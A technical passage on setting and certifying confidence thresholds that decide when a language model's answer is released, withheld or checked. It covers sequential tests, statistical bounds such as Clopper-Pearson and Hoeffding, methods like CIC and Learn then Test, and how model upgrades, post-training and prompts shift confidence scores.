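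The error rates are approximate because each test moves p by a jump, which can carry it past a threshold. If each test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others, one favourable test takes p from 0.5 to 0.8. A system that starts at 0.5 with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 therefore always stops after one test and is wrong 20% of the time. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, it continues until one verdict has occurred three more times than the other. This takes 4.8 tests on average and is wrong 1.5% of the time.

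The prior odds also matter. Alves and Vermeersch's model was right 81% of the time without any filtering by score, so a sequential test that started from 0.81 with a release threshold of 0.7 would release every answer without gathering any evidence.

Wald's thresholds are for tests that can take several observations, while c/M and 1 − c/L assume that one check settles the matter. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates as Wald's needs fewer observations on average. To set the thresholds from costs instead of error rates, an operator has to compare the cost of another observation with all its possible consequences, which usually takes a computer.

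Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is known. Repeated samples from one model don't meet this condition. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The correct answer is 1. If ten samples agreed and a system treated each as a test that is right 80% of the time, it would put the odds in favour of the answer at about a million to one. But the samples share the same gaps in the model's knowledge, so drawing more of them only shows more precisely how often the model gives that answer. If a model is right on 85% of the questions that it always answers the same way, p levels off at 0.85 however many samples the system draws, and never reaches 0.95.

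In their 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models of the time 4,326 short factual questions, had each model answer twice, and kept an answer only if the same model judged that its two answers agreed. The published averages imply that between 13% and 37% of the kept answers were still wrong, compared with 28% to 49% without this filter. Agreement was therefore useful evidence, but most of these questions have many possible wrong answers, so two independent mistakes would rarely match. This suggests that the models often repeated their own errors. An entry in a drug database, or a test that runs code, comes much closer to the independent evidence that Wald's method requires.

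### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Writing the threshold into the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer would be simpler than having an outside program compare p with the threshold. In the same 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues told the four models that they would earn 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as the penalty. The models abstained more often as t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

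Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied individual decisions by giving four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first required the models to answer every question, and measured each model's confidence in its chosen option using token probabilities recalibrated on other questions. They then repeated the questions and told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

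GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and its confidence and the threshold had about equally strong effects on its decisions. But it did not switch from answering to abstaining where the threshold equalled its confidence, as the instruction required. At 80% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 46%. The switch was also very gradual. According to the fitted curve, the threshold would have to rise by about 86 percentage points to raise the chance of abstaining from 20% to 80%. Measurement may explain some of this departure from the instruction, since a model's internal confidence need not match its recalibrated token probabilities.

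Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the wording that worked for GPT-4o, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. This was reasonable for studying how the model decides, but the need for such a search means an operator can't assume that any particular wording will work on a given model.

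Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. The main experiment used 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon stated the scoring rule at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". Moon also ran the same test on several larger models. The table shows how often models abstained.

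| Model | No extra line: 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | With extra line: 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small models | 24% / 20% / 19% | 93% / 91% / 92% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% / 36% / 37% | 97% / 98% / 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% / 17% / 19% | 63% / 66% / 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% / 16% / 14% | 38% / 40% / 41% |

The extra line had a very large effect on the small models, but the threshold had almost none. The threshold also barely changed the abstention rates of Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, which had plenty of room to rise, unlike rates already above 90%. One of the small models made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, abstaining at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one.

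The models may have lacked accurate estimates of how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer with a stated probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the small models averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, so it could apply a threshold to a probability it was given, but it did not do so for its own answers when no probability was supplied.

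Training helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain correctly at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which was not in the training data, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 90% after Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence still made it answer almost every question.

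A threshold applied outside the model can't fail in this way, since raising it can only reduce the number of answers released. Moon asked the small models whether their answers were correct, recalibrated the probabilities on labelled answers, and applied the threshold in code. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, this gate released 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. The gate scored clearly better than the "I abstain" prompt at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of.

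These results come from older models answering short factual questions. Newer models may follow a stated threshold more closely. An operator can test this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking for answers that appear at a strict threshold but not at a lenient one. A high abstention rate at a single threshold is no evidence that the model is using the threshold.

### Disputed costs and unreliable probabilities

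The main objection to deriving thresholds is that it replaces one arbitrary number with three. Nobody knows exactly how many checks are worth making to avoid one wrong drug target, and a hospital's lawyers, pharmacists and finance department would give different figures. Kalai and colleagues accept this objection for public tests. They call it impractical to match penalties to real-world harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, so that every model faces the same rule.

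An operator can set these costs more easily than the designer of a public test can, because a gate serves one application with known users. Choosing a round number doesn't avoid the dispute about costs, because any threshold implies a ratio between them. The Wi-Fi diagnosis system that sends every case with confidence below 0.70 to a person behaves as if a check cost 30% as much as a wrong diagnosis, and its operators could compare that ratio with their own estimate.

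The disagreement may also matter less than it seems. If one pharmacy manager thinks a released error is as bad as 25 checks and another thinks it is as bad as 100, their upper thresholds are 0.96 and 0.99. Among the ten scored answers, they would treat only answer A differently. Before debating the figures, they can run the gate on past outputs with both sets and count how many decisions change. If many do, the disagreement is worth discussing, and they can discuss the specific answers affected.

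The need for a calibrated p is a more serious difficulty. When the gate releases an answer that it should have checked, the average loss is L times the distance between the upper threshold and the true probability. With equal stakes, a perfect checker and a threshold of 0.7, mistaking a true 0.65 for 0.75 loses only 5% of the harm of an error. In the pharmacy, mistaking a true 0.90 for 0.98 loses, on average, four times the harm of a check on every such answer. When stakes are high, probabilities therefore need to be most accurate at the top of the scale, where errors are rare and hard to measure.

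Recalibrating on labelled answers helps only when the new questions are similar to the labelled ones. At a threshold of 0.75, Moon found that gating on the original probabilities did worse than never answering, and gating on the recalibrated ones did slightly better. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to a set that included many obscure subjects, the gate again did worse than never answering.

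If the operator can't trust p but has labelled answers, the costs can still determine the thresholds. The operator tries many pairs of cut-offs on the raw score, adds up the cost of every released error, withheld correct answer and check for each pair, and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. This works for any score, including one that isn't a probability. However, like Nandakishore's threshold, these cut-offs are tuned on labelled answers, so they will tend to do worse on new ones.

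## Certifying a threshold from labelled answers

A tuned threshold tends to miss its target because the operator picks it for performing well on the calibration set, and that performance is partly luck. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) measured how often this happens with Laya and with Jev, a commercial model that also gives a probability to each possible answer. In each of 190 evaluations, they drew thousands of calibration sets from one pool of graded answers, set a threshold on each set and checked it against the whole pool. Thresholds that merely met the target on the calibration set missed it on the pool too often in 147 evaluations, while thresholds certified with the method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) missed it too often in none.

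A certified threshold includes a margin for chance variation in the labelled sample. The operator asks whether the true error rate could plausibly be above the target, even if the observed rate is below it.

### The procedure

CIC, the method of Dong and Shinnou, is a recent version of this procedure for language models. The operator first chooses two numbers. One is the target α, the highest acceptable error rate among accepted answers. The other is the allowance δ, the acceptable chance that the procedure returns a threshold whose true error rate is above α. The steps are then:

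1. Fix a grid of K thresholds before seeing any grades.
2. Collect a calibration set of questions like those the gate will receive. Run the model on them, then score and grade each answer.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted answers, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
4. From n and k, compute an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with confidence 1 − δ/K.
5. Take the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If no threshold passes, return "unattainable".

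The operator has to settle the model, the prompt and the scoring method before using the grades, because the bound treats them as fixed.

Suppose the hospital pharmacy grades 600 answers and tries five thresholds on p, with a target of 10% and an allowance of 5%. Splitting the allowance equally across the five thresholds leaves 1% for each, so each bound must hold with 99% confidence. The counts in this table are invented, and the last two columns give the bounds from two standard formulas.

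| Threshold on p | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 16.2% |
| 0.90 | 220 | 3 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| 0.80 | 360 | 7 | 1.9% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 450 | 27 | 6.0% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| 0.60 | 520 | 47 | 9.0% | 12.4% | 15.7% |

An operator who looked only at observed error rates would choose a threshold of 0.60. The Clopper–Pearson bound certifies 0.70. The Hoeffding bound certifies 0.80, which releases 90 fewer answers than 0.70.

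The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, uses the exact binomial distribution. It is the error rate b at which a sample with k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ/K:

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/K, summing over j from 0 to k.

At the threshold of 0.70, b is 9.1%. If the true error rate were 9.1% or higher, at most one sample in a hundred would contain 27 errors or fewer, so the observed count of 27 is strong evidence against a rate that high.

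Hoeffding's bound is simpler to compute. It adds a margin to the observed rate:

k/n + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n).

The Hoeffding margin depends only on the number of accepted answers, so it is as wide when 1% of them are wrong as when half are. The count of wrong answers varies much less when errors are rare, which is why the Hoeffding bound is so loose for a good gate. The exact bound is never higher, and any statistics library can compute it, so an operator has little reason to use Hoeffding's formula here.

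Dividing δ by K is the Bonferroni correction. If each of five bounds had a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one was too low could reach 25%, and the procedure is more likely to select thresholds whose bounds came out low. With a 1% chance for each bound, the chance that at least one is too low can't exceed 5%.

Nandakishore's threshold of 0.70 would not have passed. Its acceptance rate on the other half suggests that it accepted about 670 of the 1,000 calibration answers. If so, the exact bound corrected for twelve thresholds is about 12.6%, above the 10% target. No bound corrects for recalibrating the scores on the same answers, so recalibration needs a separate set of labelled answers.

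### How many labels a certificate needs

The smallest useful calibration set is one in which every accepted answer is correct. If the true error rate were α, the probability of n correct answers in a row would be (1 − α)ⁿ. The threshold passes once this falls to δ/K, which requires

n ≥ ln(δ/K) / ln(1 − α).

For a 5% target, an allowance of 5% and a single threshold, n is 59. The table gives other cases, again with no errors.

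| Thresholds tried | 5% target, exact bound | 1% target, exact bound | 5% target, Hoeffding | 1% target, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 | 600 | 14,979 |
| 20 | 117 | 597 | 1,199 | 29,958 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 986 | 1,981 | 49,518 |

These counts include only accepted answers, so the pharmacist has to grade more than that. If the gate accepts a fifth of all answers, a 1% target with 20 thresholds needs about 3,000 graded answers to yield about 600 accepted ones.

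A grid of 1,000 thresholds needs only about three times as many labelled answers as a single threshold, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of K, the number of thresholds. The target matters far more, since dividing it by five multiplies the requirement by about five.

Each error among the accepted answers increases the number needed to certify a threshold. For a 5% target and a single threshold, that number is 59 with no errors, 93 with one, 124 with two and 153 with three. If a gate's true error rate on accepted answers is 2.5%, certifying a 5% target with 20 thresholds takes about 560 accepted answers, including 14 errors. An operator with a few hundred labels and an ambitious target will therefore probably see "unattainable" often, even when the gate's true error rate meets the target.

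### CIC on seven models

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all several generations old. The models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The score was semantic entropy from ten samples. The researchers split each dataset in half 100 times, set a threshold on one half and measured the error rate on the other. This table shows the trivia results with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The averages cover only the splits in which CIC returned a threshold.

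| Model | Wrong with no gate | 5% target: released | 5% target: wrong | Splits with no threshold | 10% target: released | 10% target: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 34 | 51.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 3.7% | 4 | 83.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 0 | 99.9% | 8.8% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 3.9% | 0 | 92.9% | 9.2% |
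| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0 | 93.7% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 99 | 56.7% | 8.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 56.7% | 3.7% | 0 | 89.1% | 9.0% |

The error rates are mostly about one percentage point below the target because of the margin. How many answers a gate can release depends heavily on how well the score ranks them. OpenChat and Qwen2.5-7B make errors at nearly the same rate, but at the 5% target OpenChat's gate releases 67% of answers and Qwen's releases 39%.

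With the Hoeffding bound, the 5% target was unattainable in every split for six of the seven models and in 52 of 100 splits for the seventh, Llama. On CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-7B got 41% of the questions wrong, and neither bound ever produced a threshold for it at the 5% target.

A smaller calibration set should make the gate stricter without making it less reliable. Wang, Duan and colleagues found this on TriviaQA with *COIN*, an earlier method that CIC builds on. When they cut the calibration share from half the data to a tenth, the error rate of the released answers fell from 12.6% to 10.2%, against a 15% target.

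In COIN's results on CommonsenseQA, the Hoeffding version appeared to keep more correct answers than the exact version (92% against 79% for Vicuna-13B at a 25% target). The Hoeffding bound is looser, so it can't certify a more permissive threshold, and the difference must come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues scored a trial as zero if its test error rate exceeded the target. The exact bound leaves a smaller margin, so its trials more often exceed the target slightly and score zero.

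### When the algorithm departs from the theorem

CIC's main theorem is correct, but it covers a different procedure from the paper's printed algorithm. The theorem assumes a grid of K thresholds fixed in advance and allows each one a failure probability of δ/K. The algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold, computes each bound with the full δ, and keeps the loosest threshold that passes.

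Suppose the score is useless, so that answers are wrong slightly more than 5% of the time at every threshold, and that the target and the allowance are both 5%. No threshold meets the target, but the scan will accept one if the first 59 answers are all correct, or if the first 93 contain at most one error, the first 124 at most two, or the first 153 at most three. The chance of at least one of these is about 11%, more than double the allowance, and it keeps growing as the scan continues. A score that ranks well reduces the risk of accepting a bad threshold, because the error rate then climbs steeply and few thresholds have error rates just above the target.

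Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the exact guarantee applies most cleanly to a preset grid. They defend the full allowance as fixed-sequence testing, one of the methods in *Learn then Test*. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strict to loose, and tests each one with the full δ. The operator stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. This needs no correction for K because, to certify any bad threshold, the procedure must first pass the earliest bad one in the sequence, which has probability at most δ. The argument depends on stopping at the first failure, but CIC's algorithm continues after a failure, and a later success replaces any threshold it had found before.

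The experiments don't show how much this matters in practice. The average error rate exceeded the 5% target in two cases, reaching 5.7% for Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, where only one split returned a threshold, and 5.5% for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, where 14 splits did. Neither case by itself contradicts the theorem. An "unattainable" result counts as a success under the guarantee, so when few splits return a threshold, most of those thresholds can miss the target without violating it. Dong and Shinnou also don't report the δ they used, so the number of violations can't be compared with the number allowed. That comparison would also require the number of splits, out of all 100, in which the procedure returned a threshold that missed its target.

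Brom and Weigang examine a similar scan that goes through the thresholds in ascending order, using a bound from a Beta distribution. They show that it has the guarantee of Learn then Test only under extra conditions, but it accepted more answers on average in 128 of their 190 evaluations and fewer in none.

The simplest remedy is to fix the grid and divide δ by K, as in the theorem. The bound loosens only slowly as K grows, so even a fine grid is practical.

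Fixed-sequence testing is the usual alternative. In the pharmacy example, testing from 0.95 downwards using the full 5% at each threshold gives bounds of 4.7%, 3.5%, 3.6%, 8.2% and 11.4%, so the procedure stops at 0.60 and returns 0.70, the same threshold as before. The procedure can fail at the first threshold if that threshold accepts too few answers. If the sequence had begun at a threshold that accepted only 20 answers, all correct, the bound would have been 13.9% and the procedure would have returned no threshold.

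For the same reason, adding a stop to CIC's algorithm would not fix it. The scan begins with a single accepted answer, and even if that answer is correct, the bound is 95%. COIN's formula has the same problem because it requires every stricter threshold to pass as well, which is impossible if the strictest one accepts only one answer. The practical procedure that COIN describes requires only the largest threshold that passes, so it is again a scan without a stop.

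Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided the problem in their example, an image classifier with a 15% target, by leaving out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. They also describe a version that splits δ among several starting points. An operator can use scores from a pilot run to find a starting threshold that accepts at least about a hundred answers.

A third remedy is to split the labelled answers, choose one threshold on the first part by any method, and compute a bound for it on the second part. The bound needs no correction for multiple testing because only one threshold is tested on the second part. The drawback is that if this threshold fails the test, there is no other to use in its place.

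### Similar guarantees with different meanings

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this kind of guarantee to modern neural networks. Most earlier systems with a reject option required users to assign penalties to errors and rejections, which Geifman and El-Yaniv considered hard to do for decisions such as disengaging an autopilot. Their method has the user set a target error rate instead. The algorithm uses binary search to look for the threshold and computes the exact binomial bound at each step. With m labelled images, the search takes about log₂ m steps (13 for 5,000 images), so the algorithm divides δ by that number.

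On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they asked for at most 1% errors with 99.9% confidence. The resulting gate accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the classifier got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee has the same form as CIC's, in that the error rate among accepted outputs is below the target with probability 1 − δ. Their proof sketch treats the threshold at each step as fixed, although the search picks it based on earlier results. The argument still works if the error rate never falls as the gate loosens, because the search can then reach a bad threshold by only one route.

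*Learn then Test* extended the guarantee to several thresholds and several kinds of error at once, without assuming that stricter thresholds are safer. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and it keeps the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. With probability 1 − δ, every setting it keeps meets the target, so the operator can then choose among them by any criterion, such as speed or acceptance rate.

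Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied a related technique to language models. Their main guarantee is weaker, partly because it limits the share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly. A gate that releases 10% of answers can meet a 5% target even if half of the released answers are wrong, because only 5% of all questions then get a wrong answer.

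The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The rule takes the loosest threshold at which (wrong released answers + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target α, where n is the size of the whole calibration set. This adds a margin of about 1/n, far smaller than Hoeffding's, so the gate can release more answers. But the average error rate is then very close to α, so an operator, who has only one calibration set, may easily get a threshold whose error rate exceeds α.

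Raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers released. The technique relies on this, which is why it doesn't use the error rate among accepted answers. That rate can rise with the threshold, as it did among the ten scored answers when the threshold went from 0.7 to 0.8.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give guarantees that hold with high probability. In one, the operator splits the calibration set into about ln(1/δ) parts, finds a threshold on each and uses the strictest. With probability 1 − δ, the share of questions answered wrongly is then at most 2.72 times α. An operator comparing products therefore needs to know which error rate a "guaranteed 5%" refers to, and whether it holds with a stated confidence or only on average.

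### Certificates from a hundred labels or fewer

Many operators can't afford to grade several hundred answers, and two recent studies show what smaller samples can support.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to judge which of two answers to a question is better. They accepted Jev's verdict if its confidence reached a threshold and otherwise sent the pair to GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much per judgment. They wanted the combined system to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 judging every pair, rather than to meet a target error rate among accepted answers.

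They compared two ways of choosing the threshold on a small labelled sample. The point rule takes the loosest threshold with a measured loss of at most two points. The lower-bound rule subtracts a margin for sampling error first. For each pair, let d be 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule requires that

mean(d) − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of d.

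Li and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples from 1,850 labelled pairs and tested each resulting threshold on the remaining pairs. Thresholds chosen by the point rule lost more than two points in 40–50% of draws, and using more labels did not lower that share. Thresholds chosen by the lower-bound rule lost that much in about 5% of draws, with either 96 or 192 labels. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which satisfied the point rule. The lower bound for that threshold was a loss of 4.3 points, so the lower-bound rule chose 0.95 instead.

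They then ran the lower-bound rule live on 570 new pairs from two collections on which Jev is weak. The rule set strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, which sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on both collections and cost 75.5% as much.

The lower-bound rule is still an approximation, because it assumes that the average of d follows a normal distribution and doesn't correct for trying several thresholds. It fails when the combined system and GPT-6 are right and wrong on the same pairs throughout the sample, because s is then zero, the margin is also zero, and any sample size passes. An exact bound for no losses in 100 pairs would still allow a loss of 3 points, which is above the limit. The live test is good evidence that the rule works on these tasks, but the rule doesn't certify a threshold in the strict sense.

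Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, used exact bounds on even smaller samples. Wagner separates two failures that a single score mixes up, answering a question wrongly and answering a question that has no answer. The gate has a threshold for each, one on the model's confidence in its answer and one on a probe that predicts from the hidden state whether the question is answerable. Wagner set both thresholds on one part of the data and tested them unchanged on another, which had 28 to 41 unanswerable questions and 18 to 23 wrongly answered ones. The targets were to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to release at most 50% of the wrong answers. Wagner allowed each bound a 5% chance of failing, so that both would hold together with 90% confidence.

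The gate met both targets on two of five models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it answered none of 41 unanswerable questions, which gives an upper bound of 7%, and released 3 of 18 wrong answers, which gives a bound of 38%. On Qwen2.5-3B, it answered one of 28 unanswerable questions, and the bound of 16% narrowly missed the target. One error in 30 questions would have met it. The gate did not meet a target for wrong answers stricter than 50% on any model.

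These bounds run in the opposite direction from CIC's. They limit the share of wrong answers that are released, but a user wants to know the share of released answers that are wrong. The two shares can differ a lot. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly, and its gate released about 75% of those correct answers. If it also released 38% of the wrong ones, as the bound allows, about 41% of the released answers to answerable questions would be wrong.

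To check the procedure, Wagner repeated it on 100 random splits for each of four models. It issued certificates in 18 to 68 of the splits, depending on the model. On the test data, the certified limit on unanswerable questions always held, and the limit on wrong answers failed in at most 5.6% of the certified splits, or one in 18. The procedure was therefore about as reliable as it should be, but whether an operator got a certificate depended a good deal on the split. Wagner also warns against trying several pairs of targets and reporting the one that passed, because this brings back the problem of many tests.

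A gate with a grey zone can split δ between its two thresholds in the same way. The pharmacy could use half of δ for the upper threshold, which bounds the share of released answers that are wrong, and half for the lower threshold, which bounds the share of withheld answers that are correct.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate with a 5% error target and 95% confidence means that the procedure produces a bad threshold from at most 5% of calibration sets. With any other set, no more than 5% of released answers are wrong on average. The certificate does not give the probability that an individual answer is wrong, even for one that barely clears the threshold.

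The average can also hide a high error rate in one group of questions. Suppose nine in ten of the pharmacy's released answers concern adult medicines, with 3% wrong, and the rest concern children's doses, with 20% wrong. The overall error rate is 4.7%, which meets a 5% target. Li and colleagues saw this with a threshold that the point rule chose for a different fallback model, GPT-5.6. Compared with that model, the combined system gained 0.8 points on one benchmark and lost 4.8 on another, because only a third of the labelled pairs came from the harder one. When they chose separate thresholds for two benchmarks with GPT-6 as the fallback, the share of draws that lost more than two points overall fell from about 5% to 0.6% with 96 labels.

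An operator who needs a guarantee for answers about children's doses must certify those answers separately. With a 5% target and a single threshold, that takes at least 59 accepted answers about children's doses, and more if the operator wants the guarantees for several groups to hold at the same time.

A certified error rate depends on how the grader defines a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer scored at least 0.6. By that standard, Qwen2.5-14B got 8.8% of all questions wrong. Wang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 with the same model and benchmark, and 19.1% of the answers their gate released at a 23% target were wrong. The two experiments also generated answers differently, so the cut-off may not explain the whole gap. A certificate based on either grader is weak evidence of how many answers a pharmacist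 would reject. The similarity cut-off is itself a chosen threshold, which an operator can check by having an expert grade a sample of the calibration answers.

The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. When Brom and Weigang tested their thresholds on about 3,000 new but similar items from outside the original pool, the methods with a bound, including Learn then Test, missed their stated reliability in two of six cases.

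## Checking whether a threshold survives a new model, prompt or text length

A threshold's formal guarantee covers one model, one prompt and one scoring method. In practice, the threshold stays the same when a provider replaces the model, a developer adds a line to the prompt, or users start asking for longer answers. Even if the questions are the same, these changes can shift the scale of the scores or alter their ranking. A new threshold corrects a shift in scale, but if the ranking has become worse, no threshold will restore the old combination of acceptance rate and error rate.

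### How rescaling moves an answer into the grey zone

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token. It converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" a probability of 0.10. The logit for "yes" then exceeds the logit for "no" by ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.197. Dividing both logits by three cuts the difference to 0.732, and the probability of "yes" falls to 1/(1 + e^−0.732), or 0.68.

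The model still answers "yes", and yes-or-no answers keep the same ranking by score, so AUROC stays the same. But a gate with a grey zone of 0.3 to 0.7 used to release this answer and now sends it for checking. To make the same decisions as before, the gate would need a grey zone of 0.43 to 0.57. If the operator leaves the thresholds alone, they act like 0.07 and 0.93 on the old scale, so more answers go to the checker.

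Raising a language model's temperature divides its logits in this way. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't change the ranking of possible next tokens. It can change the ranking of answers to different questions, because with more than two options the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose a model answers two questions with four options each. On the first, it gives its answer a probability of 0.62 and splits the rest evenly. On the second, it gives its answer 0.60, one rival 0.38 and the other two options 0.01 each. Dividing the logits by three lowers the 0.62 to 0.36 and the 0.60 to 0.42, so the second answer now ranks higher.

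### What post-training does to confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, satisfy human raters or solve problems. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) review evidence that token probabilities are generally well calibrated after the first stage and significantly worse calibrated after the second. One cause is the reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. Reward models often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right, which trains the language model to express more confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that calibration can get worse while accuracy improves, so a new version's better benchmark result doesn't justify keeping the old threshold.

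Post-training can change a model's confidence a lot. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five ways of post-training the same three base models, using questions about values. It measures confidence as 1 − H/ln k, where H is the entropy over k possible answers, so an even split scores 0 and certainty scores 1. With an evenly balanced mixture of training data, average confidence was below 0.25 after one kind of post-training, about 0.5 after another and above 0.85 after a third, even though the models had similar agreement scores. These averages fall below, inside and above a grey zone of 0.3 to 0.7. Confidence also depended on the base model. With the post-training that gave an average of about 0.5, one of the base models, OLMo 2 7B, stayed above 0.92 whatever the mixture. Value questions have no answer key, so these results show how the scale of confidence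 changes, but not whether higher confidence still goes with correct answers.

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to 14 chat models and recorded the probability of each chosen letter. These probabilities were consistently too high, and more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated. However, the probabilities of more accurate models were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. If that pattern held for every upgrade, an operator would only need to reset the threshold to suit the new model's probabilities.

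Newer evidence shows that post-training can also damage the ranking. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) started from one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it further on maths problems in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated a larger model's correct solutions. In distillation, it generated its own solutions and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each token. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each correct final answer.

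One study measured how sharply peaked each model's prediction of the first token was before the model began to reason, and tested whether this score was higher on problems the model went on to solve. The average AUROC was 0.59 for the original model, 0.53 after fine-tuning, 0.64 after distillation and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. An AUROC of 0.32 means that the score was usually higher on problems the model failed, so raising the threshold would tend to remove correct answers.

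Li, Du and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, measured the model's confidence in each after the reasoning, and let only the most confident tenth vote on the answer. Compared with a vote of all the solutions, this raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the fine-tuned model and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled model. An operator who changes models may therefore need to measure confidence at a different point in the output as well as move the threshold.

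Switching on reasoning can have a similar effect. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one correct output, such as multiplying two matrices. They compared models of the same architecture and size with and without reasoning. In relative terms, reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78% and cut calibration error by 61%, but it lowered AUROC by 23%, which would take an AUROC of 0.80 down to about 0.62. The better calibration came from the higher accuracy, since reasoning had no significant effect on calibration error once they accounted for accuracy.

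### The same answers in different prompts

A developer can also shift the scores without changing the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the size of this shift in five open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model was tested on four question sets, giving 20 pairings of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. Their token score is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so it already corrects for length.

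The token score averaged 0.149 when answers were scored after the question alone, and 0.732 when they were scored after the prompt that had produced them. These averages lie on opposite sides of a grey zone of 0.3 to 0.7, so a gate would withhold a typical answer scored after the question alone but release the same answer scored after the original prompt. The ranking of answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757 on average and increasing in all 20 pairings, so moving the threshold could not have made the two scores equivalent.

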